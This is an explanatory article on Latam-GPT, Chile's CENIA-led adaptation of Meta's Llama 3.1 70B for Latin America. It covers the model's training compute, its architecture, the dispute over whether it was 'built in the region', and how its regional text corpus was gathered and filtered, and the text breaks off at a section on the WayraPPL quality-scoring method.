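# Latam-GPT: architecture, training compute, open release and test results

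## What Latam-GPT is and the terms needed to follow its making

Latam-GPT is a large language model for Latin America and the Caribbean, similar in kind to the models behind ChatGPT. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinated the work with several dozen institutions across the region. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a model that the US company Meta had trained and published, and trained it further on about 297 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text with a regional focus. The resulting model handles Spanish, Portuguese and English. The name Latam-GPT refers to both the project and its model in general. Its developers call the first public version LatamGPT 1.0 and published it under the file name Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0.

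### How a language model is made

A language model estimates which token comes next in a text. A small program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words tend to stay whole, while rare words usually break into several pieces. In the sentence *La lengua del pueblo mapuche es el mapudungun* ("The language of the Mapuche people is Mapudungun"), which refers to an Indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, *mapudungun* is such a rare word. Alexandra García, who handles data and partnerships for the project, gives a rule of thumb of one token for every four characters of Spanish in *ILIA 2025* (2025). That report is a yearly index of AI in Latin America from CENIA and the UN's economic commission for the region. By her rule, the example's 45 characters, including spaces, come to about eleven tokens.

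The model turns those tokens into a prediction by running them through a long calculation. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are its parameters, or weights, and LatamGPT 1.0 has about 70 billion of them. The model's design, called the Transformer, lets it use all the earlier tokens at each point in the text, so after *es el* it can still take *lengua* and *mapuche* into account.

Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are worthless. During training, the model predicts each token of a real text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual token. If the model gave the right token a probability *p*, the error is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 6.9 when *p* is one in a thousand. The program then changes every parameter slightly, in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. The learning rate sets the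 size of that change. Averaging the error over a whole text and raising *e* to that average gives the text's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts it. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of one in twenty at every point.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train a model. In a talk in Lima, *Latam GPT* (2026), Omar Florez, who leads pre-training for the project, used the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. For a 70-billion-parameter model, one pass over the eleven tokens about Mapudungun would take about 4.6 trillion operations. Developers split the work of training across many specialised chips, and the chip in Latam-GPT's training plans is Nvidia's H200.

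Pretraining is the long first round of next-token training, and it produces a base model. Meta did the pretraining. According to Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's figures, the company used more than 15 trillion tokens of publicly available online data, with a cutoff of December 2023. A base model can continue a text but has not been trained to answer requests. If asked *¿Cómo se llama la lengua del pueblo mapuche?*, it may answer, or it may continue with four more quiz questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

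CENIA's team then did two things to Meta's base model, which the developers describe in the model card, the page that accompanies the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models:

- **Continued pretraining (CPT)** is more next-token training, on new text. Here the text was LatamGPT Corpus 1.0, the 297 billion tokens already mentioned, or about 2% of the quantity that Meta had used. At this stage the model would read many documents like the sentence about Mapudungun.
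- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** uses example requests paired with good answers, such as the question above followed by *Se llama mapudungun*. The arithmetic is much the same, but the model learns to respond to a request. A base model that has gone through this is an instruct model. Meta made its own instruct version of Llama 3.1 70B, which matters later because it is an obvious rival.

Continued pretraining changes the same 70 billion parameters that store what the model learned earlier, so making *mapudungun* more probable can damage what it learned about algebra or English. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Two remedies are a lower learning rate and replay, which means mixing text like the original training data in with the new.

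Meta did the pretraining for LatamGPT 1.0, on roughly fifty times as much text as CENIA's team later added. The regional work consists of the corpus and the two later stages. The project's Hugging Face profile page, *LATAM GPT*, describes the model as "built entirely in the region", from data collection to post-training, which does not fit LatamGPT 1.0.

### Open weights and open source

A model has open weights if anyone may download its parameters and run or modify it on their own machines. Open source, in the stricter sense, also requires the training code, enough information about the data for others to build an equivalent model, and a licence that allows any use. Press reports and officials often call both kinds of model "open source", as does Linna (2026) in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, an article for the European Commission's open source observatory.

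"Open weights" is the safer description of LatamGPT 1.0. The weights are released under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, and the developers wrote in the model card that the corpus, a data catalogue and a technical report would follow. The project aimed to be more open than this, as Florez's slides list open code, training data and benchmarks among its features.

### CENIA and its partners

*What is Latam-GPT* (De Santos, 2026) describes CENIA as a private corporation with public funding. Its then director, Álvaro Soto, explained in TVN's *Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA* (2025) that it works on research, technology transfer and outreach. Four organisations gave it the most support on Latam-GPT.

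Chile's Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation backed the project from the start and, according to Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), coordinated support from other countries. CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, helped fund it. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, provided technical help and the servers for training. Data Observatory, a Chilean foundation, helped process more than a billion documents and design the systems that clean and sort the text.

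Sources disagree on how many others took part. Marca Chile, the country's official promotion site, counted more than 30 institutions and 60 AI specialists on the day of the launch. Two days later the consultancy Access Partnership, in *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026), reported more than 60 institutions and close to 200 specialists. The model card lists more than 75 institutions. The alliance is unlikely to have doubled in two days, so these figures probably count different kinds of participation, such as signing a data agreement or joining a working group.

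Latam-GPT's developers list 20 countries and territories covered by their data, from Mexico to Argentina. The only Caribbean places on the list are Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Puerto Rico, all Spanish-speaking, so Haiti and Jamaica are absent.

### The problem the project set out to solve

CENIA's case begins with the small share of Spanish and Portuguese in training text. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports estimates by Latam-GPT's promoters that Spanish makes up about 4% of the data used to train large AI models and Portuguese about 2%. These estimates are for large models in general and may not hold for Llama 3.1.

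If the 4 per cent share holds for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training data includes 600 billion tokens of Spanish, twice the size of the entire LatamGPT corpus. That is plenty for learning grammar and everyday vocabulary, so the small share is weak evidence that existing models write bad Spanish. The 4 per cent figure also combines Spain with Latin America and Portugal with Brazil, so coverage of any one Latin American country might be thinner than it suggests.

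Florez's argument about rare words is more convincing. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which means the thousandth most common word appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. Names, institutions and dialect terms from Latin America are rare in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on. Each appearance of a word is a chance to adjust the model's parameters, so a model gets far more chances to learn *pueblo* than *mapudungun* or the name of a provincial governor. Adding more web text of the same sort doesn't change the proportions, so developers have to rebalance the data deliberately. To do this, CENIA went to universities, national libraries and parliaments for text, much of which web crawlers had never picked up.

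Whether existing models do worse on Latin America has to be tested, and some of the evidence offered so far is thin. The news agency AFP's launch report, published as SpaceDaily's *Latam-GPT* (2026), gives the example of ChatGPT depicting a typical Chilean man in a poncho with the Andes behind him. This is one anecdote about a stereotype and shows little about factual knowledge. Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's chief executive, made a broader claim in an interview with Bove (*Inteligencia artificial*, 2026), saying that AI models make more errors when they answer questions about Latin America.

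To measure regional knowledge, CENIA built two sets of questions. It generated CHOCLO from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and collected Trueque from people in the region through a live chat. vgaraujov's *Local Knowledge at a Price*, an early independent test, found that Latam-GPT improved on local knowledge but mostly scored lower than Llama 3.1 on general tests.

In *ILIA 2025*, Soto described the goal as a model that specialises in questions about Latin America. He did not want a rival to ChatGPT. He compared Latam-GPT to an engine around which governments, universities and companies would build their own applications, such as a translator or an assistant for municipal paperwork.

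The project also had a political purpose, usually described as technological sovereignty. "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu," President Gabriel Boric said at the launch. Florez argues more specifically that whoever owns the models decides what they censor, what they cost and when to retire them. Open weights help with this, since nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a ministry runs on its own servers. They help less with dependence on outside companies for base models and computing. Latam-GPT still needed Meta's base model and Amazon's machines, and Access Partnership raised the reliance on global cloud companies as a strategic question in the week of the launch. The region's most direct gains were a corpus and a team with experience of training at this scale, which is a narrower kind of independence than the speeches suggested.

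### Dates, 2023 to December 2026

News coverage uses the word "launch" for several events. The official launch was a ceremony on 10 February 2026 at the studios of the broadcaster TVN. Two days later, Access Partnership still listed the licence terms, and whether anyone could download the model's weights at all, as open questions. The weights came out more than three months after the ceremony. Claims about LatamGPT 1.0 from before the end of May therefore rest on the project's own statements, because outsiders had no copy to examine.

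- **October 2023:** CENIA begins work on Latam-GPT.
- **February 2025:** CENIA and the science ministry present the project to the public. Valverde (2025), in *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power*, gives June 2025 as the date for the official launch.
- **During 2025:** The team replaces its plan for a model of about 50 billion parameters with the adaptation of Llama 3.1 70B, and training gets under way.
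- **10 February 2026:** President Boric and the project's partners launch Latam-GPT in Santiago.
- **29 May 2026:** The weights of LatamGPT 1.0 appear on Hugging Face, according to the listing by the hosting company Featherless, *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026). The public announcement follows on 1 June.
- **October to December 2026:** CENIA has a two-year cooperation agreement with Microsoft, whose first phase runs until February 2027. Its new director, Pablo Barceló, plans another version of the model, as Zecchetto (2026), in *Los planes del nuevo director del Cenia*, reports.

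## 2023 to mid-2025: from a planned 50-billion-parameter model to Llama 3.1 70B

When CENIA and Chile's science ministry presented Latam-GPT in February 2025, they planned a smaller model than the one they eventually published. InfoQ's *Latin America Launches Latam-GPT to Improve AI Cultural Relevance*, which covered the announcement at the AI Action Summit in Paris, put it at 50 billion parameters and described it as "comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3.5", the model behind the first ChatGPT. Valverde gives a figure of 55 trillion parameters, which must be a mistake for 55 billion, since a model of that size would be nearly 800 times larger than LatamGPT 1.0.

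Neither article names a base model. Meta released Llama 3 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so the 50-billion figure suggests that CENIA meant to train a model of its own design from scratch.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 was loose, because OpenAI has never published that model's size. GPT-3.5 was also a modest target for 2025, because Meta's free Llama 3.1 70B had already passed it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, reports that the instruct version of Llama 3.1 70B did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on 12 of 13 tests. Llama scored 83.6 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 70.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, and 86.9 to 51.4 on MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in several languages. These are Meta's own comparisons, but the margins are wide.

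### The missed dates and the change of plan

In February 2025 CENIA promised a mid-year launch, as Buenos Aires Times' *LatAmGPT* (2025) reported, and Semanario Local (2025) still gave June as the date on 3 April. On 17 June Chilean officials named September instead, according to Reuters' *Latin American countries to launch own AI model in September* (2025). By mid-August the date was late 2025, and The World's *An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America* (2025) reported that this first version would go mainly to developers and institutions, with a tool for the general public to follow. The project missed that date too, with the launch ceremony coming eight months after the original June target and the weights almost a year after it.

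None of these announcements included a reason for the delay. It probably happened partly because the team changed the model's size and starting point during the same months, and partly because the University of Tarapacá's new computing centre, which was part of the February plans, was still unfinished when *ILIA 2025* went to press.

The plan included Llama by June 2025, when a news summary, *Latin America Plans Regional AI Model Launch September*, described Latam-GPT as based on Llama 3. Carlos Aspillaga, an engineer at CENIA, came close to explaining the choice in Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*. He thought the region could still "adopt and adapt existing techniques", but that the chance might be gone in five years.

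The 50-billion-parameter figure kept appearing after the plan changed. WIRED's interview with Soto, *Latam-GPT: Meet the Open Source AI of Latin America* (2025), still gave that figure and the GPT-3.5 comparison in September. In late November, Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) combined "around 50 billion parameters" with a Llama 3 base, although no model in Meta's Llama 3 range has that size. *ILIA 2025*, which drew on interviews with the team, already gave the correct figure, 70 billion. Most likely, CENIA made the switch between February and June and journalists kept copying the February number.

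By the launch, press coverage mostly reflected the move to Llama 3.1 70B. bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* gave both the 70 billion parameters and the Llama 3.1 base. Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026) named the correct base but gave 70 billion as the number of training words. It also dated the first version's release to September 2026, months after the weights came out.

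### The compute arithmetic

Omar Florez set out the case for continued pretraining in his 2026 talk in Lima, under the motto "Reuse, do not re-train". His estimate of six operations per parameter per token can be written as a formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Two are for making a prediction, when the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum. The other four are for learning from the error. The training program works back through the layers, calculating how the error depends on each layer's input and how it depends on the parameters, and each of these calculations takes two operations per parameter.

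The rule leaves out some smaller parts of the computation, but it works well for models of this kind. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure in Meta's paper, though Meta may have used the same rule to get it.

Florez applied it to two ways of making a 70-billion-parameter model:

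- **From scratch, on 2 trillion tokens:** 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- **Continued pretraining, on 300 billion tokens:** 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP

The slides give these totals as 840 million and 126 million petaFLOPs (one petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). One slide omits the prefix and lists the whole budget as "126M FLOPs", which is less than the 420 billion operations needed for a single token. Another slide labels both runs "from scratch", although the smaller one is the continued pretraining run. The 126 million petaFLOP total hardly changes with the final corpus of 297 billion tokens.

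Continued pretraining therefore takes 15% of the compute of training from scratch, and it produces a much more thoroughly trained model. By the same rule, Meta used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train Llama 3.1 70B on 15 trillion tokens. If CENIA had trained a model from scratch on Florez's larger budget, it would have used about 13% as many. By starting from Meta's weights, CENIA got all of Meta's training and added another 2%.

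The from-scratch plan still had a sensible balance of parameters and tokens. Meta's team had used many small training runs to find the best way to divide a compute budget between the two. For 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, it arrived at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, with the ideal number of tokens growing as compute to the power 0.53. Scaling this down to 8.4 × 10²³ operations gives roughly 65 billion parameters and 2.2 trillion tokens, close to the numbers on Florez's slide.

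But this kind of optimum gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, and getting the best possible model of a given size requires longer training. Meta trained its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models for longer because this improves a smaller model's answers without raising the cost of running it. CENIA could not have paid to train a model on fifteen trillion tokens itself, but Meta was releasing its trained models for free.

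The supply of regional text also favored continued pretraining over training a new model. In *ILIA 2025*, Alexandra García counted about 200 billion tokens from partner institutions, and 4.5 trillion with web and collaborative data included. If the team had used each document once, the partners' text would have made up only about a tenth of a two-trillion-token run. Much of the rest would have come from the web, and Meta had already trained Llama on a great deal of web text. In a continued-pretraining budget of 300 billion tokens, the partners' text would make up about two-thirds.

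There was a case for training a model from scratch, as Switzerland did with an open multilingual model that Brookings cites as an example. This approach gives a country control over the tokenizer, training text and release terms. According to Brookings, it also requires sustained public investment and centralised capacity, and a loose alliance of institutions in many countries has little of either.

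In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-cost option, developers freeze the original parameters and train small extra modules inserted between them. This can be enough to teach a model a style or a narrow task, but it is less suited to hundreds of billions of tokens of new facts. Brookings places CENIA's approach between LoRA and training from scratch, which is right about the effort involved. But continued pretraining depends on Meta just as LoRA would, because both need somebody else's finished model.

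### The architecture that came with Llama

LatamGPT 1.0 has the same internal design as Llama 3.1 70B. The main dimensions, from Meta's paper, are 80 layers, a width of 8,192, 64 query heads, 8 key-value heads and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Following the unfinished sentence *La lengua del pueblo mapuche es el* through the model shows what these dimensions mean.

The tokenizer replaces each piece of the sentence, called a token, with its number in the vocabulary. The model looks up that number in a table to get a vector, a list of 8,192 numbers that initially represents the token. The vector then goes through the 80 layers in turn. Each layer adds to it in two steps, first attention and then a feed-forward calculation.

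**Attention.** This step brings in information from earlier tokens. To continue the sentence after *el*, the model needs to know from *lengua* that the next word should be a language, and from *mapuche* which one. The layer computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query stands for the information that would help at this point in the text, the key for the kind of information a token holds, and the value for the information itself. If *q* is the query for *el*, and *kⱼ* and *vⱼ* are the key and value of token *j*, the layer calculates

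output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ is proportional to exp(q·kⱼ / √128)

and scales the weights *wⱼ* so that they add up to one. The product *q·kⱼ* is large when query and key match. If *lengua* and *mapuche* match well, their values make up most of the output.

Every layer does this 64 times in parallel, with 64 query heads of 128 numbers each, so that different heads can pick up different relations between words. There are only eight key heads and eight value heads, each shared by eight query heads. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention in Meta's paper, is meant to make the model faster. While the model writes an answer, the computer must keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and sharing cuts that store to an eighth. It also saves about 9.4 billion parameters compared with using 64 key heads and 64 value heads.

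**Rotary positions.** The formula above does not depend on how far apart two words are. To add this information, the model treats each query and key as 64 points on a plane, each given by a pair of numbers, and rotates every point by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query at position *m* with a key at position *n*, their positions affect the result only through the distance *m* − *n*. Pairs that rotate quickly are useful for close neighbours, and slower ones are useful over long stretches. Meta slowed the rotation compared with Llama 2 so that the model could handle longer texts, and Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once. The rotations follow a fixed formula and add no parameters.

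**Gated feed-forward layers.** The second step works on each token separately. One matrix (a grid of parameters) expands the token's vector from 8,192 numbers to 28,672. A second matrix, with different parameters, also expands the original vector to 28,672 numbers. The model passes this second list through a smooth function that pushes most negative values close to zero, then multiplies the two lists number by number. A third matrix shrinks the product back to 8,192 numbers. The second list acts as a gate, letting the model use some of the 28,672 channels for a given token and almost shut off others.

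After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score for each vocabulary entry, and the scores become probabilities. If the training worked, the first piece of *mapudungun* gets a high probability.

These details are enough to calculate the parameter count. Meta's paper rounds the vocabulary to 128,000 entries, but the released model has 128,256 because 256 are reserved for special tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a text.

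| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67.1 million |
| Keys and values | 2 × 8,192 × 1,024 | 16.8 million |
| Attention output | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67.1 million |
| Feed-forward matrices | 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 | 704.6 million |
| Rescaling factors | 2 × 8,192 | 0.02 million |
| **One layer** | sum of the above | **855.7 million** |
| 80 layers | 80 × 855.7 million | 68.45 billion |
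| Input and output vocabulary tables | 2 × 128,256 × 8,192 | 2.10 billion |
| Final rescaling factors | 8,192 | 0.008 million |
| **Whole model** | | **70.55 billion** |

The total is about 70.6 billion parameters, which rounds to 71 billion. That is why the project's Hugging Face listing, *LatamGPT*, shows the model as "71B". The difference from "70B", Meta's rounded product name, doesn't come from added parameters.

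Four-fifths of Llama 3.1 70B's parameters are in its feed-forward matrices. The model is dense, meaning it uses all 70.6 billion parameters to process every token. The main alternative, a mixture of experts, uses only some of its parameters for each token. Meta chose the dense design because it is more stable in training.

Llama 3.1's design was fairly ordinary. Meta's team wrote that it does not differ much from Llama 2's, and attributed the improvement mostly to better and more varied data and a larger training run. A model that CENIA designed in 2025 might well have looked similar, but CENIA could not have reproduced the values of Llama 3.1 70B's 70.6 billion parameters.

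### What further training leaves in place

Continued pretraining can change any of those values, but some of Meta's decisions are hard to undo.

CENIA did not replace the Llama 3.1 tokenizer. Meta had taken 100,000 of its entries from OpenAI's tiktoken tokenizer and added 28,000 for languages other than English. Each entry has its own row in the model's input and output tables. With a new tokenizer, the 2.1 billion parameters in those tables would no longer have matched the tokens, and the 80 layers would have received input they had never been trained on. Developers can add entries to an existing vocabulary, but the new rows start untrained. The Hugging Face model card lists no added entries and includes an instruction to keep the tokenizer supplied with the model.

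This is probably only a small disadvantage for Spanish and Portuguese. Meta measured 3.94 characters per token on English text, and García's rule of thumb for Spanish is four. The Spanish figure seems optimistic for a vocabulary built mainly around English.

Tokenization is less efficient for Indigenous languages. Brookings mentions Quechua, which builds long words out of many parts, and Mapudungun, which has complex verbs. A tokenizer with few entries for those parts will split the words into small fragments. A model can still learn from fragments, but every sentence takes more tokens and therefore more compute. LatamGPT 1.0 is meant for Spanish, Portuguese and English, so the problem would mostly affect later versions, if CENIA keeps Llama's tokenizer and adds the Indigenous languages it has discussed.

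According to Microsoft Azure, Meta released the base model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 23 July 2024, 22 months before the LatamGPT 1.0 weights came out. Meta's training data stops in December 2023, so any information LatamGPT has about later events must come from CENIA's corpus. The model card lists difficulty recognising outdated information as a limitation. vgaraujov tested LatamGPT against two models about two years newer than its "2024-era base" and attributed part of the gap in general ability to this age difference.

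The starting weights also reflect Meta's choice of training text, which was about half general knowledge, a quarter maths and reasoning, 17% computer code and only 8% multilingual text. That 8% is about 1.2 trillion tokens for all languages other than English. The promoters estimate that Spanish makes up 4% of training data. The share for Llama 3.1 is probably lower, since 4% would be half of the multilingual text, as much as French, German, Portuguese, Hindi and all the others combined.

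CENIA's contribution looks more substantial next to the multilingual text in Meta's mix than next to the full 15 trillion tokens. Its 297 billion tokens equal about a quarter of that multilingual text, even if part of the regional corpus is in English.

Meta also cut back categories that are over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. It was not targeting any particular region, but many questions about Latin American culture are about arts and entertainment. CENIA could add such material to its own corpus but could not restore what Meta had left out.

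Meta's paper describes a program that sorts web text into 176 languages, and Meta officially supports eight. Brookings incorrectly describes the Llama base model's corpus as "spanning over 1,500 languages".

### The claim that the model was "built in the region"

The project's own profile page uses the phrase "built entirely in the region", and other sources make similar claims. Florez's slides introduce LatamGPT as the "first foundational model trained in Latin America". Convergencia Latina's *How Latam-GPT was built, the LLM made by and for Latin America* (2026) describes it as "designed entirely in and for the region", directly below a summary that names Meta's Llama 3.1 as the base. Latin America Reports wrote that the model was "trained specifically in Spanish and Portuguese", which cannot be true because its pretraining text was overwhelmingly English and code.

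Some of this comes from a loose use of the word "architecture". CENIA started from Llama 3.1's trained weights, and on the figures above, Meta's pretraining accounts for 98% of the compute used before fine-tuning. Latin America Reports and bne IntelliNews both relate Latam-GPT to the Llama 3.1 architecture, which anyone can copy from Meta's paper. That wording suggests that CENIA took only the design and trained the model from scratch.

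Compute is a crude measure of who made a model, because it is counted the same way regardless of whether the training text is Python code or comes from a national library in the Andes. The regional teams gathered the new text and carried out both of the later training stages, so nearly everything that distinguishes Latam-GPT from Llama is their work. It would be fair to call the model "adapted in the region". The model card's description is similar, with the phrases "developed from Latin America and the Caribbean" and "built on top of Llama 3.1 70B".

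Sources conflict on where the model was trained. Marca Chile's *Chilean scientists will develop an artificial intelligence model* (2025) placed the training at centres such as the University of Tarapacá's, but according to *ILIA 2025*, that centre was not yet running and was intended for future versions. The same case study describes the first version as "currently being trained in Chile" but also lists Amazon servers in the United States among the places where the computing happened, so "trained in Latin America" describes the people more accurately than the machines.

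How much building on Llama matters depends on the project's goal. In February 2025 Soto hoped the region would "gain some independence" and have a say in how the technology affects society. If the goal was know-how, continued pretraining works quite well, because a team has to solve many of the same problems as in pretraining from scratch, such as splitting a 70-billion-parameter model across many chips. But CENIA will again need someone else's base model for its next version unless it finds several times the compute.

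In *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (2026), Ezequiel Rivero, a researcher at Argentina's national research council, raises a harder problem under the heading "the sovereignty paradox": large AI companies can adapt their own models to Spanish and Portuguese at very little cost. The compute figures support this. CENIA's whole compute budget for continued pretraining is about a third of one per cent of the compute Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. A company that wanted to match LatamGPT could easily pay for the training, but would find it harder to get the text that CENIA's partners supplied by agreement.

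## The training text: how it was gathered and filtered

The text that CENIA's partners supplied is part of LatamGPT Corpus 1.0, the 297 billion tokens used for continued pretraining. According to the model card's brief description, the corpus covers the 20 countries and territories already mentioned, and its subjects include food, dialects, festivals, mythology, politics, sport, medicine and the hard sciences.

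The card does not break the corpus down by source, language or country, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is Brazilian, in English or from the open web. The developers promised a data catalogue with more detail. The page for Spain's public language model, *ALIA 40b*, has fuller documentation. Its developers list their sources and explain that they halved the share of English and computer code and doubled that of Spain's official languages.

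### Text from partners and from the web

CENIA's staff began with institutions they already knew. *ILIA 2025* names Datysoc, a Uruguayan laboratory for data and society, Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina, three Mexican research centres and the council of Chilean university rectors. The team had hoped for 100 gigabytes of text and had over 900 within a year. Omar Florez also went to the Peruvian Congress in 2025 to ask for data from its institutions.

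Much of this material is official or scholarly. El Cronista's *El proyecto que busca poner a América Latina en el mapa* mentions court rulings, stenographers' transcripts from national congresses and documents on human rights violations in Uruguay, some of which the team had to scan and convert to text. Brookings also mentions Peruvian library records and Colombian school textbooks, and The World mentions news stories and oral histories that existed on paper. Such sources are rich in names, places and institutions but probably weaker on everyday slang, since judges and textbook authors avoid it.

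The partners supplied a small share of the text collected. The case study in *ILIA 2025* contrasts the partnerships with mass web scraping and credits them with more than 8 terabytes of plain text, but by its own figures the partners supplied 900 gigabytes, about 11% of 8 terabytes. By Alexandra García's count, their 200 billion tokens were under 5% of everything collected. Most of the rest came from the web. Florez's slides show Common Crawl in Spanish, Portuguese and English as the starting point for the pretraining dataset, with focused collection and synthetic text added to it.

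The team had already published one large set of filtered web text, *RedPajama's High Quality Spanish subset*, which contains 128.9 million documents from RedPajama v2, an open collection built from 84 snapshots of Common Crawl. Grading every document with a large model would have cost too much, so the team had Llama 3.1 70B grade 550,000 samples for educational quality. They then trained a small classifier to predict those grades on a scale from 0 to 5, ran it over the whole collection and kept documents that scored 2.5 or more.

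This method removes spam and advertising well, but it favours text that reads like a textbook. A chat about football in Rosario would probably score badly, however much Argentine vocabulary it contained. The set is 1.2 terabytes, or nearly 300 billion tokens. That is as large as the whole of Corpus 1.0, so the team cannot have used all of it together with the partners' text, and they have not said whether they used any.

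### The conflicting figures

Most of the published numbers are consistent once converted to the same unit. García's rule of four characters per token works out to about four bytes per token, since a character of plain Spanish text takes up about one byte.

| Published figure | Converted | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 12 terabytes | 3 trillion tokens | The plan in early 2025 |
| 4.5 trillion tokens | 18 terabytes | Everything collected, including web text |
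| More than 8 terabytes | 2 trillion tokens | Collected text, perhaps after some cleaning |
| 900 gigabytes | 225 billion tokens | Text from partners |
| 297 billion tokens | 1.2 terabytes | LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 |
| 230 billion words | About 300 billion tokens | The same corpus, counted in words |

Euronews (2026) and other outlets reported 8 terabytes at the launch, which is thus about seven times the size of the final corpus. The figure of 300 billion tokens is the final corpus's size rounded up, and was also the target for version 1.0. The count of 230 billion words is based on about three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English. Spanish words are longer, so 200 billion may be more accurate.

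The 12-terabyte figure comes from an early-2025 interview in which Rodrigo Durán of CENIA described a model with 55 billion parameters. El Cronista equated it with "300 billones" of tokens, which is Spanish for 300 trillion. That is a hundred times too many, since 12 terabytes of text is about three trillion tokens, the number Valverde reported. Training 55 billion parameters on three trillion tokens would take about 9.9 × 10²³ operations, close to Florez's estimate for a model trained from scratch. This is further evidence that CENIA first meant to build its own model.

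The count of 2.6 million documents is harder to place. WIRED gave the exact total as 2,645,500, and Rivero later attributed all 8 terabytes to these documents. That would make the average document about 1,500 pages long. They cannot be the whole of the smaller final corpus either:

297 billion tokens ÷ 2.6 million documents ≈ 114,000 tokens per document

By García's measure of a page, that is about 220 pages, far too long for an average that includes web pages and news stories. The billion documents that Data Observatory processed give a more realistic figure. If they made up the 8 terabytes, they averaged about 2,000 tokens each, and Corpus 1.0 would contain around 150 million documents of that length. The 2.6 million documents are probably a catalogued part of the partners' material, which included books and other long texts.

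Those documents are still the only ones with a published breakdown by country. Brazil had 685,000 (26%), Mexico 385,000, Spain 325,000, Colombia 220,000 and Argentina 210,000. Brazil has about a third of Latin America's people, so it was somewhat under-represented. Spain is missing from the model card's list of countries. The team may have dropped the documents from Spain or not counted them as regional.

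The number of institutions grew over time. Buenos Aires Times reported more than 30 in February 2025, along with 60 experts, which is one source of the figure of 60 sometimes given for institutions. WIRED reported 33 partnerships that September. García counted over 40 signed agreements for *ILIA 2025* and another 40 in preparation, so the model card's figure of 75 is plausible for mid-2026. TeleSemana reported about 60 institutions in October 2026, but that figure is probably out of date, since several outlets used it around the launch.

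### Why the team went looking for rare words

Florez's argument for collecting regional text rests on Zipf's law, which also makes it possible to estimate a word's share of a text from its frequency rank. In a language with a vocabulary of *V* words, the word at rank *r* makes up a share of the text of about

f(r) = 1 / (r × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/V

For a million different words, *H* is about 14.4. The most common word makes up 7% of the text, and the thousand most common words make up half. The word at rank 100,000 appears once in 1.4 million words, and the rarest appears once in 14 million. Since a model learns from its errors on the tokens in the text, half of the training is spent on words it had already learned well.

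The argument is weaker for single words than the slides suggest. Llama's training text was so large that even very rare words came up often. If it included 200 billion words of Spanish, a word that makes up one in every 14 million appeared about 14,000 times, which is plenty for learning what it means. The shortage is more serious for specific facts, such as who governed a province in 1950 or what people call a dish in one valley. The web may have only a handful of pages on these. Context also reports that a large share of the text about Latin America comes from Spain or is translated from English.

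Meta's pretraining text was about 50 times larger than the new corpus of 297 billion tokens, so a name has to be 50 times as frequent in the new corpus to appear there as many times as in Meta's text. If Spanish made up 4% of Meta's data, using only Spanish text would make Spanish words 25 times as frequent, and the choice of sources would only have to double a name's frequency relative to ordinary Spanish text. Transcripts of the Peruvian Congress would easily do that for Peruvian politicians, but more Spanish web pages of the usual kind would not.

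Synthetic text, which a language model writes, is another way to raise the count. From one page about Mapudungun, a model can produce a summary, a dialogue and ten questions with answers, so the same fact appears in many wordings. This works best when the model is given a reliable page, because without one it can only repeat what it learned from the same unbalanced web, including the mistakes. bne IntelliNews reports that the 8 terabytes included synthetic datasets made to fill gaps. CENIA has not said how much of the final corpus is synthetic or which model wrote that text. It likely falls within the 60 billion tokens that Florez's plan set aside for a blend of high-quality and question-and-answer text.

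### WayraPPL, a cheap way to score documents

The team needed a quick way to measure the quality of a billion documents. Perplexity is one possible measure, since very low perplexity often indicates boilerplate or repetition, and very high perplexity can indicate a botched scan. But calculating it requires running a language model over every document. *WayraPPL* (Florez, 2025), a short talk at the LatinX in AI event of the NeurIPS research conference, presented a faster substitute. The name combines *wayra*, Quechua for "wind", with PPL, the usual abbreviation for perplexity.

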